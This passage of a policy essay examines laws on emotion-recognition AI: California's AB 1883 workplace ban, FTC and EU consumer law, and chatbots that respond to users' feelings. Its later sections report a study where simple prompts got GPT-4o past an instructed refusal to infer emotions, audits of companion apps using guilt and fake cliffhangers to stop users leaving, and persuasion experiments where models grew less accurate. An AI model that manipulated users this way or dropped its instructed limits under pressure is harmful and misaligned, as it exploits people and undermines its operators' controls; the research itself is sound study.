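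The final text does not limit the ban to biometric systems, because legislators removed that limit. An employer might still argue that they were thinking only of such systems. Their examples were mostly biometric, and ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the ban as covering predictions from biometric data. But legislators knew that the bill could affect chat platforms, because local governments had warned the Assembly privacy committee that it might prohibit Teams and Slack. The committee answered that employers could keep such tools as long as they did not use them for the forbidden purposes.

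Small changes to the product would make the case harder. If the software reported only a department's average mood, its vendor could say it made no inference about "an individual", though this would be less convincing if it scored each person before averaging. Software that predicted resignations might also fall outside the ban, since an intention to leave is not an emotion. The privacy committee's analysis also mentions Teramind, a monitoring product that can alert managers to a "toxic" tone in messages. It is debatable whether that is a judgement about the message or about its author's anger, and the law does not define "emotional state".

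A manager could also copy the messages into a separate chatbot and ask who sounds unhappy. The chatbot might not count as a surveillance tool by itself, because the chat platform collected the messages. A court could close that loophole by treating the platform and the chatbot as one system, which the phrase "any system" in the definition would allow.

### What counts as safety

The law's safety clause is ambiguous. It lets an employer use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could exempt any tool used to ensure safety, or it could allow such a tool only if it does not infer emotions or collect neural data.

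Barnes & Thornburg takes the second view. *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026) states more loosely that employers can still use AI surveillance for safety. The trade publication HR Dive likewise reported that the bill would permit surveillance tools for that purpose.

The difference matters for products such as SmartCap, a headband that measures brain waves to warn mine workers and others when they are tired. The EU's emotion ban does not cover devices that detect only fatigue. California's ban covers AI that collects neural data, so if SmartCap uses AI, employers there may use it only if the law treats safety as a separate exemption.

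The bill's history supports reading the clause as a separate exemption. Until July, the clause allowed safety tools only if they did not contain AI that made inferences from workers' emotions or neural data. Legislators then deleted that condition, and the official summary of the July version described safety as an exemption. The wording also supports this reading, since "or otherwise" seems to introduce tools with some other purpose. But the summary of the final version mentions only the federal exemption. The privacy committee had also said that the original clause clarified that the bill did not ban surveillance technology in general, which a clause can do without exempting anything.

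If California's clause does exempt safety uses, the exemption is loose. The European Commission limits the EU's equivalent to what is strictly necessary and forbids employers to reuse the data, but California's clause sets neither condition. A company could say that it scores chat messages for anger to prevent violence at work, then consult the same scores when deciding on promotions. A court could reject that excuse if it found that the company didn't really use the tool "to ensure safety", but the clause gives it little other basis for doing so.

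The federal exemption is much narrower. It covers the development of aircraft for national airspace and of products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. It applies only if the employer is complying with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract and the tool is reasonably necessary to comply. For example, a defence contractor whose contract required brain monitoring of test pilots could monitor the pilots but not its accountants.

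### Who can enforce the ban

The final text of the bill does not give workers a right to sue. Earlier versions let a worker or a union sue for damages, but the 13 August amendments struck out that provision. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* and an Assembly analysis reproduced by CalMatters both confirm the deletion. GovBuddy's own summary still includes the right, but it describes an older version of the bill.

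Legislators deleted the provision that expressly allowed workers to sue, but one paragraph of AB 1883 still lists "an employee" among those who may recover a penalty, alongside the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. A worker's lawyer could cite that paragraph, but the deletion would make it a weak basis for a lawsuit. A better route may be California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue on the state's behalf for many civil penalties under the Labor Code. AB 1883 is part of that code but does not mention the act, so courts may have to decide whether the act applies.

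Otherwise, officials enforce the ban. The Labor Commissioner, who mainly enforces wage and retaliation laws, may investigate, order temporary relief, issue citations and sue. Public prosecutors, such as the attorney general and district attorneys, may also sue. They can ask a court to order the employer to stop, and can seek punitive damages and legal fees.

The penalty is at most $500 per violation, and the law does not explain how to count violations. In the chat example, with 400 employees and 250 working days a year, the possible totals for the first year are very far apart:

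| What counts as one violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| The whole monitoring programme | $500 |
| Each employee | $200,000 |
| Each employee on each working day | $50 million |

Barnes & Thornburg warns that penalties could add up this way. An employer would point out that the March version of the bill set the penalty at $500 "per employee for each violation" and that legislators removed "per employee" in April. That helps the employer's case, but each employee the software scores could still count as a separate violation. Illinois had the same problem deciding whether each scan was a separate violation, but people there can sue for themselves.

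The Senate Appropriations Committee expected enforcement to cost the commissioner's division about $2.5 million a year, equal to 5,000 maximum penalties. The commissioner does not have to recover that money, but enforcement is optional, and the office could easily give priority to unpaid wages. The office would also need to hear about violations, but AB 1883 does not require employers to tell staff about their monitoring, and an employee cannot see a mood score on her manager's screen. California's general privacy law gives employees of larger companies some rights to know what data their employer collects, but Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, noted that the law does not cover public employers or small firms.

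### The arguments for and against

The unions' main example was software from Verint, formerly Cogito, that monitored call-centre workers for the insurers MetLife and Humana. According to the unions, it checked that agents sounded happy and receptive, and reported to supervisors which agents had received the most suggestions. The unions argued that such software may misread cultural differences in expression and label some ways of speaking "aggressive", and that nobody outside the vendor can see why it does so.

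The Assembly privacy committee called the practices in the bill "scientifically questionable" and described the tools' accuracy as an open question. Its analysis relied largely on news reports and vendors' marketing, and cited no experiments on emotion recognition. The research by Barrett and colleagues better supports the committee's criticism, at least for faces. It applies less to software that analyzes messages, because a message like "I can't face another week of this" reveals much more about a worker's feelings than a frown does.

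Oakland Privacy argued that people's silent thoughts and daily feelings are "literally what privacy is made of", and that employers want access to them to control workers more completely. This objection does not depend on the software making errors, and more accurate software would strengthen it. The law gives no scientific reason for the ban, so a vendor with a better product could not argue that the law's stated justification had disappeared, as it might under the EU ban.

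Business groups, including TechNet and the California Grocers Association, replied that a blanket ban would prevent legitimate uses, such as software that detects shouting or calls for help, in-vehicle tools that detect unsafe driving, and tools that flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Most of these do not need to infer an emotion. Software can detect a shout without classifying the person as angry or frightened, and a camera can show that a driver is holding a phone. Flagging behaviour towards customers is less clear-cut. A tool could lawfully report that an agent had insulted a caller but not that he had sounded hostile, so it could miss rudeness expressed only through tone.

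Local governments argued that the bill was vague and would endanger routine security tools. They also objected to restricting public employers because of complaints about private ones. They said most public employees already have bargaining rights and legal protection against unfair dismissal. Those protections help workers contest a dismissal, but are less useful to a clerk who does not know that software has been rating her mood.

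Fresno County objected that the bill would let employees sue and would impose penalties of $500 per employee. The Assembly's analysis of the final bill still included this complaint, though legislators had by then removed both the right to sue and the words "per employee". Despite such concessions, the main opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce and the League of California Cities, were still against the bill in late August, when the Senate passed it 28 to 9 and the Assembly approved the final version 56 to 8.

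## Consumer protection law: HireVue, the FTC and unfair commercial practices in the EU

California's AB 1883 protects employees but not shoppers. Shoppers depend mostly on general consumer law, which prohibits misleading and unfair business practices without mentioning faces, emotions or AI. EPIC, the research group that has called for bans on emotion recognition, tried to use this kind of law against HireVue's video interviews. On 6 November 2019 it filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US government's main consumer protection agency. Two years later, job applicants sued HireVue in Illinois over its face scans.

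### What EPIC alleged and what HireVue changed

HireVue's AI assessments scored applicants partly on their facial expressions, but applicants could not see their scores, according to EPIC's *In re HireVue*. More than 100 employers had used the assessments on over a million people, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database.

EPIC accused HireVue of deception because the company denied using facial recognition. HireVue may have meant only that it did not identify people by their faces, but the FTC had used "facial recognition" more broadly, to include technology that analyses a face to predict expressions or emotions. This part of the complaint was about what HireVue called its technology, so a ruling on it would not have settled whether anyone can measure "emotional intelligence" from a video.

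EPIC's second accusation, unfairness, came closer to that question. EPIC argued that secret and unproven algorithms invaded applicants' privacy and deprived them of work, that applicants could not opt out, and that employers had other ways to choose staff. It described the losses as missed chances to "contract" with employers, probably because the law on unfairness protects consumers and a job applicant is not obviously a consumer.

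Bloomberg Law reported that an FTC spokeswoman confirmed the agency had received the complaint but declined to comment further. The FTC never announced any action against HireVue. The agency has no duty to act on such complaints or to explain why it doesn't.

HireVue dropped facial analysis anyway. In a January press release, HireVue (2021) said it had removed the feature from new assessments in early 2020 because language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis no longer added much. According to EPIC (2021), the company also acknowledged the public outcry and said the technology "wasn't worth the concern". These explanations are compatible, since a feature that adds little is easier to give up when it attracts bad publicity. EPIC's complaint may have added to that publicity, but no regulator forced the change.

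HireVue said it dropped facial analysis because it had found applicants' words more useful than their faces. It kept analysing their speech, intonation and behaviour. Laws that single out biometric data, such as the EU's workplace ban, may no longer cover a product that switches from faces to words. The switch makes no difference under the FTC's general powers, because a secret, unproven score can be just as unfair when it comes from a transcript.

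HireVue also published an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, which concluded that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors examined only one assessment, for people early in their careers. Even a perfect result would have been little evidence against EPIC's complaint that the scores were unproven, since a test can treat all groups equally and still measure nothing useful.

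### Deception and unfairness under Section 5

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC can win a case by proving either.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the misleading claim or omission is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. Companies also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A vendor that advertises "95% accurate emotion detection" without proper tests is therefore breaking the law even if the figure later turns out to be right.

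Unfairness is harder to prove. Since 1994, the statute has allowed a practice to be found unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Suppose a shopping app uses the way a customer taps the screen and her messages to customer support to estimate how frustrated she is. When the estimate is high, the app stops showing her cheaper products and offers a single expensive one with next-day delivery.

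Whether this is deceptive depends mainly on what the app tells her. If it claims to list products by "best value", the claim is false, because the list depends on her mood. The claim is also material, since a customer who knew why the cheaper products had disappeared would probably look elsewhere. If the app makes no claim about how it selects products, the FTC would have to argue that the omission is misleading because customers assume that their mood doesn't affect what they see.

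In August 2026 the FTC made a similar argument about prices. Its *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) concerns prices that businesses set for individual customers using personal data or inferences from that data. The proposal does not treat personalised prices as illegal in themselves. Baker McKenzie's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Framework for Personalized Pricing* (2026) explains that where customers reasonably expect everyone to pay the same, a business should disclose that the price is personalised and on what basis. A false explanation can be deceptive too. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* gives the example of a shopper who thinks she is getting a loyalty discount when the seller has raised the price because she seems unlikely to compare offers. A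 frustrated shopper is presumably also less likely to compare offers. But the proposal is about prices, and the app in the example charges everyone the same for the same product.

To find the app's conduct unfair, the FTC would first need to show a substantial injury. If the app has two million customers and steers 10% of them into spending an extra $3 each, they lose $600,000 in total. Small losses can be substantial when enough people suffer them. Under the FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness, however, emotional harm is not normally enough. The agency would therefore count the $3 but probably not the app's exploitation of someone's bad mood. If the more expensive product was worth the extra money, there might be no injury at all. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum consider the loss of autonomy the deeper harm, but it is the hardest to recognise under Section 5.

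The FTC would more easily show that customers could not avoid the injury, because they didn't know about it. That becomes harder once the app tells them. In its press release on the pricing proposal, the agency suggests that informed customers could use a virtual private network or a private browsing session, or avoid the retailer. A private network or browsing session wouldn't stop an app from measuring how hard someone taps. Avoiding the retailer would work if the customer reads the notice and has somewhere else to shop. So a company can weaken both kinds of case against it by disclosing what it does, even though some manipulation works on people who know about it.

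Finally, the company could argue that the app might use the same frustration score to send an annoyed customer to a human agent or give her a discount. That is a reasonable defence of using the score for those purposes, but the app could offer both without hiding the cheaper products.

### Biometric software and claims about accuracy

In May 2023 the FTC adopted a policy statement on how it would apply Section 5 to biometric information. The FTC's announcement mentions technologies that claim to determine people's "personality traits, aptitudes, or demeanor", which includes much emotion recognition. The statement covers photographs and voice recordings and is not limited to software that identifies people, as Jenner & Block's *FTC Signals Greater Scrutiny of Biometric Information and Technologies* points out. A billboard that reads the moods of passers-by without identifying them is a difficult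 case under the Illinois biometric law, but it is much less likely to fall outside the FTC's statement just because it doesn't identify anyone.

The FTC said unsupported accuracy claims could be deceptive. It also listed conduct that could count towards unfairness, such as secretly collecting biometric information, failing to assess foreseeable harm beforehand, and failing to check that the technology keeps working as expected.

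The statement seems to remain in place, but companies should not count on it lasting. The FTC's listing for *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act* now describes Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya, the three commissioners who adopted it, as former members. In September 2026, their successors withdrew an older statement on health apps in *Rescission of Policy Statement*, partly to avoid unnecessary guidance. They could withdraw the biometric statement for the same reason. Withdrawal would have limited effect, because the statement creates no duties and Section 5 would still apply.

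Under its 2023 statement, the FTC expects companies to test whether their technology affects some groups worse than others, according to *FTC Adopts Policy Statement on Biometric Data* (2023). This expectation already conflicts with current policy. In August 2026 the agency announced in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* that it would no longer bring any discrimination claims under Section 5, arguing that Congress had never given it that power. An emotion recognition system that misreads older customers far more often than younger ones is therefore unlikely to face an FTC case on that ground. A future FTC could reverse the policy without formal rulemaking, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*.

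The FTC can still act if a vendor makes false claims about bias. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no racial or gender bias and was among the most accurate on the market. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The company settled and agreed not to misrepresent the software's accuracy or its performance across different groups. A vendor of emotion recognition could face a similar case, and given the evidence that Barrett and colleagues reviewed, it might struggle to support a claim that its software can detect anger from a scowl.

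The FTC can also act against businesses that use poor software. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on face recognition in a settlement with the FTC, which called the software inaccurate and biased. Rite Aid denied wrongdoing, according to Biometric Update's *Rite Aid’s proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years*. Both cases were about error. A lender that used accurate software to find anxious people, and made no false claims about it, would not have broken the rules that the FTC enforced against IntelliVision.

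### Manipulative design without emotion recognition

The FTC has had more success against "dark patterns", interface designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. In 2023 it sued Amazon for enrolling people in Prime without proper consent and making it hard to leave. To cancel, customers had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, a process Amazon staff called "Iliad" after Homer's long epic. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

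An investigator could click through Amazon's pages, which were the same for everybody, and the FTC could point to them as evidence. It did not need to show that Amazon knew how any particular customer felt. An app that adds an extra page only for customers who seem about to give up would leave investigators much less evidence.

The FTC could seek a penalty from Amazon because a separate statute covers online subscriptions, so the size of the settlement doesn't show that manipulation is generally expensive. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of getting money back for consumers in court. The usual result is an order to stop, with fines if the company breaks it. The FTC can also make a company delete what it built with improperly obtained data, as it did with the face recognition models of the photo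 app Everalbum. Deletion could hurt a company more than a fine if its advantage lies in a model of its customers' moods.

### Unfair commercial practices in the EU

The EU's counterpart is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It covers dealings between businesses and consumers, so HireVue's applicants could not have relied on it, but it would apply to the shopping app.

Under the directive's general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts consumers' economic behaviour, or is likely to. "Material distortion" means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have made. (The AI Act's ban on manipulative AI borrows some of this language.)

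Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an authority does not have to prove that the customer lost money. If an app's tactics lead her to buy an expensive product when she would otherwise have chosen a cheaper one, it doesn't matter that the expensive one was worth its price. The Court of Justice has also held that entering a shop is a transactional decision, so the distortion can occur well before the purchase. The directive is therefore a better fit than Section 5 of the FTC Act for the idea that manipulation is wrong because it interferes with a person's choice.

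The relevant choice is normally that of the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In a 2024 case about Compass Banca, an Italian lender that offered insurance alongside its loans, the Court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. An authority still has to show that such biases were likely to do so in the circumstances.

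When a business targets a group, its practice is judged by the effect on the average member of that group. The directive also gives special protection to people who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", if the business could reasonably foresee the effect on them. A woman who has spent twenty minutes failing to reset her password doesn't fit any of these categories. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidance from 2021, however, vulnerability can also depend on a person's situation, and authorities can assess a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the single person it targeted. That seems the only sensible approach to an app that treats each customer differently, though a court could find it hard to reconcile with the directive's closed list.

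The directive separately bans aggressive practices, which significantly impair freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on the consumer. Under the 2021 guidance, using information about people's vulnerabilities could qualify. In one example, which closely resembles the concern about Facebook's leaked document, a business learns that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood because of events in their personal life and times its emotional advertising accordingly.

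Authorities judging whether a practice is aggressive must consider whether the business exploited a misfortune or circumstance "of which the trader is aware" and which is grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A bereavement would be grave enough, but annoyance with an app probably would not. Emotion recognition could make awareness easier to prove. A salesman can say he didn't know a customer was distraught, but a company would find that difficult if its software had recorded a distress score of 0.93 a second before the offer appeared.

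Other EU rules fill a few gaps. Online sellers must tell customers when they have personalised a price through automated decision-making. They don't have to explain what the price depends on, and the duty doesn't cover personalised product selection. The Digital Services Act bans manipulative interface design on online platforms, but excludes practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR, so the ban adds rather little. The Act also bars platforms from targeting advertisements through profiling that uses the GDPR's sensitive categories of data, which do not include emotions.

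### Broad standards and the problem of proof

Consumer law avoids the disputes about definitions that arise under the more specific laws, such as whether a transcript is biometric data, whether stress is an emotion or whether a voice measurement could identify someone. Suppose the shopping app's developer replaced its frustration score with a general-purpose model that chose whichever offer was most likely to sell, without labelling any emotion. The EU's workplace ban would be a poor template for regulating that system, but under consumer law, regulators and courts would still examine what the app led customers to believe and how it affected their choices.

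Those questions are hard to answer. An authority would need to know what the app showed frustrated customers, what it showed calm ones, and what the frustrated customers would have bought otherwise. The best evidence would be the company's own experiments. If it had randomly switched the feature on for half of its frustrated customers and found that they spent 8% more, that would be good evidence of an effect on spending, though an authority would still have to show that the app had impaired their decisions rather than offered them something they liked. The FTC can demand such records, as it has from companies that run chatbots. But it first needs a reason to ask, and customers who each see a different screen can't easily compare what they were shown. A company that lets a model adjust its offers continuously may also never have run a controlled experiment.

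A case also normally begins after the practice has affected people. By the time an authority has gathered its evidence, the company may have replaced the system several times. An outright ban avoids much of this delay, because an inspector who finds a mood score for employees on a manager's dashboard does not have to show that it changed anybody's behaviour.

Broad standards also give officials a lot of discretion. The FTC has five seats but only two commissioners, both Republicans (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president may remove them. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, but most states have similar laws that let them. In the EU, consumer organisations can bring cases and harmed consumers are entitled to remedies, so less depends on a single agency. National authorities can also fine companies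 for widespread cross-border breaches, and in some cases the maximum fine must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. Actual fines can be much smaller. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined Epic Games about €1.1 million for pressing children to buy items in the game Fortnite, which Epic contested.

### The planned Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission concluded in October 2024 that EU consumer law was not protecting people well enough online. Its review, the Digital Fairness Fitness Check, estimated that harmful practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. In response, the Commission held a public consultation on a Digital Fairness Act from July to October 2025 and scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so businesses are unlikely to face new duties before 2028.

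The Commission's plans cover dark patterns, addictive design, influencer marketing, subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and unfair personalisation. Examples of unfair personalisation in the consultation documents include advertising and pricing that exploit personal problems, financial difficulties or negative mental states. Such a rule would explicitly cover emotional targeting, whether the company inferred the customer's state from her face, messages or purchases.

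BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, wants the law to go further and make businesses prove that their practices are fair when only they have the relevant evidence. The maker of the shopping app would then have to produce its records or lose the case. Small businesses would reasonably worry about having to prove a negative, but a company that already measures how each change affects its sales could also measure whether the extra sales come from frustrated people.

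A specific ban would spare authorities some of the work of showing that a practice distorted people's choices, but it would bring back a definition for companies to work around. If the Digital Fairness Act prohibited targeting "negative mental states", the app's developer could rename its frustration score "purchase readiness" and argue that this is not a mental state. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by keeping the general test alongside any new list. The directive already combines a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end, with a general test that authorities can use for anything the blacklist misses.

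## Chatbots that respond to users' feelings

A chatbot sold as a general assistant can adjust to a user's mood even if its developer didn't build it to recognise emotions and makes no claim about them. If a customer types "this is the third time I've asked", a language model will usually apologise and get to the point, because people tend to answer irritated messages that way in the text it learned from. The system doesn't need to compute a mood score, because the irritation affects the reply directly, much as the message's topic or language does.

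Some researchers want chatbots to anticipate moods as well. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation*, mention customer service agents that notice growing frustration before the caller gives up, and support chatbots that respond before a user expresses distress. But on one set of recorded conversations, none of their trained models did meaningfully better than assuming that a speaker would feel the same as the last time they spoke. The models had some success at predicting whether a speaker's mood was about to change, but not in which direction. Wen and colleagues ran all their experiments on one laptop, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models.

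### What a voice adds to the words

In early voice assistants, one program transcribed the user's speech and a language model received only the text. Many newer systems, called "end-to-end", convert the sound itself into numbers that the language model uses directly, so tone, pauses and laughter can affect the reply. In *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, He, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested what one such model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could pick up from a voice.

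The researchers tested emotion recognition with 174 recordings of actors speaking neutral sentences in a happy or an angry voice, and presented each as a client talking to a paralegal. They instructed GPT-4o to refuse any request to infer emotions at work or in education, a restriction that roughly matches the AI Act's prohibition, and then pressed it to ignore such restrictions. It refused for only 43.1% of the recordings, but always refused when it received transcripts instead of sound.

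When GPT-4o answered, it correctly labelled 84.6% of the happy recordings but only 48.3% of the angry ones. It had only two labels to choose from, so it recognised anger no better than chance, and it seems to have been biased towards "happy". The test is better evidence that refusals are unreliable than that GPT-4o recognised emotions well, and today's models are much stronger.

Another of their tests suggests that a voice can influence a model even when nobody has asked about the speaker. The researchers had 43 synthetic voices say the same sentence about being a great construction worker, and asked GPT-4o whether to promote each speaker. It recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices and 35% of the female ones, though some variations of the test produced a smaller gap or none. If the apparent sex of a voice can affect the recommendation, the speaker's mood presumably can too, but He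 and colleagues didn't test that.

He and colleagues propose that developers follow the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that each part of a system should get only the information it needs. A voice assistant that sets timers can work from a transcript, but a pronunciation tutor needs the audio. For products that need audio, developers could alter or remove features such as pitch before the language model receives them, or anonymise the voices in the training data. They also want safety tests for audio models, because many benchmarks reward models for detecting emotion.

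For voices, least privilege seems a better safeguard than training models to refuse, though critics might argue that training is simpler. The researchers got round GPT-4o's refusals with fairly simple prompts, whereas a model cannot react to a tone of voice it never receives. Least privilege does not address feelings that people put into words, and people tell chatbots a great deal.

### A definition made for specialist products

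The AI Act defines emotion recognition by a system's purpose and its use of biometric data. This definition works for a camera sold to measure boredom, but a general-purpose chatbot can fall outside it. The words of a text chat do not count as biometric data. A voice conversation may contain biometric data, but the developer can say that the system's purpose is to hold a conversation.

A definition of emotion recognition based on capability alone would be too broad, but one based on purpose is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no fixed purpose. A business might add one line to the model's instructions, telling it to notice when callers sound anxious and offer them a longer contract. That line arguably turns an ordinary assistant into an emotion recognition system. The business can delete the line in a minute, and callers never see it.

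The workplace ban has a further problem, He and colleagues point out, because whether an inference is illegal depends on where the speaker is, which the model often cannot determine. They also find it unclear whether the developer of a general-purpose model or the business using it has to prevent the inference. It seems more sensible to hold the employer responsible, since it knows whose voice the model is processing.

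Inspectors would also have less to look for, because an end-to-end model may produce only a reply, whereas specialist software produces a mood score that they can find on a dashboard. They could still test the model by playing it the same sentence many times in a calm and an anxious voice and comparing the replies. The promotion experiment used a similar method.

### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

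Companion chatbots such as Replika offer friendship, romance or support. Many of their makers earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they gain when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what six popular apps do when a user tries to leave.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user and exchange four pairs of messages with a companion. They then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in total. Two people independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

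PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

The audit doesn't prove that the companies planned these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and Character.ai advertises that its users create the characters, so a possessive reply might come from the role somebody wrote. But the replies appeared after only four exchanges, and Flourish shows that a company can run a companion without them. A company that profits from longer sessions has little incentive to remove such replies, whoever wrote them.

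To test whether the tactics work, the researchers asked 1,161 adults to talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 Americans read one of these replies from a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

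| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Demands an answer before they go | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
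| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |

(The audit also found a sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, in 3% of manipulative replies. Some replies used more than one tactic.)

All five replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell did. De Freitas and colleagues report an increase of up to 14 times in the number of messages sent after the hint. The time people stayed rose about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98. That is still a short time, and the participants were new to the companion, but an app can use such replies every day.

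Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger helped to explain why people kept writing after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, even after the chatbot had pretended to grab them. This is fairly strong evidence that the tactics work against people's decisions, which is closer to manipulation than to good service.

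The hint was also the tactic people resented least. They recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it made them no keener to quit the app, warn others about it or hold the company liable. An authority that relies on complaints would therefore hear more about begging and grabbing than about the hint, which works best.

None of these replies required the chatbot to detect how the user felt. Everyone in the same group received the same words, and the system only had to recognise a goodbye. The hint also worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

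### Whether knowing the person makes AI more persuasive

Much of the worry about emotion recognition assumes that a system with more information about someone can influence them more. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the findings on personalised persuasion as conflicting, and the best-known positive result has recently weakened.

That result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people took part in ten-minute online debates against either another person or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81%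 higher than when the opponent was a person without the facts. When GPT-4 lacked the facts, the odds were 22% higher, a difference small enough to be chance.

These figures compare GPT-4 with people. Measuring what the personal facts contributed requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original paper reported that the facts gave GPT-4 a significant advantage (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim after finding a calculation error. The corrected estimate is still a 49% increase in the odds, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 3% to an increase of 128% (P = 0.07). With only 150 debates for each combination of opponent and information, the experiment can't rule out a very large benefit from personal data or no benefit at all.

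*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had a far larger sample. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement with a statement out of 100 before and after the conversation. Some models were given the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, or were trained using such information and demographic details. This personalisation made the models 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no personalisation method added more than one point.

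Other changes had larger effects. Telling a model to fill its arguments with facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. For open-source models, generating at least 12 replies and choosing the one most likely to change the user's mind added 2.32 points. Both papers could be right, since a benefit as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured falls well within Salvi's wide interval. For political arguments, I would give the larger study much more weight.

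Experiments with newer models also suggest that the amount of information matters most. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity.

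Under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's distinction between persuasion and manipulation, giving people facts is ordinarily persuasion. But in the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A user who changes her mind because of a dozen confident statements, several of them false, has been misled, even if the system had no information about her feelings.

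These results do not establish what happens when a chatbot detects users' emotions. The two large projects were mainly about opinions on public issues, and the personal data they used consisted of facts and views that change little during a conversation. A person's mood can change within a minute, and a companion or sales chatbot may only need to reach someone at a vulnerable moment to influence them.

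Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, come closest to testing this. In their study, 24 people wore virtual reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. The participants learned about this only halfway through.

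Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Overall, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. After the researchers revealed the sensing, the gap in persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points. They found no clear evidence that the effect of sensing on opinions shrank too, although such a small experiment could easily miss a change. Disclosure always came halfway through, so the ratings gap may have shrunk because people had grown tired of arguing.

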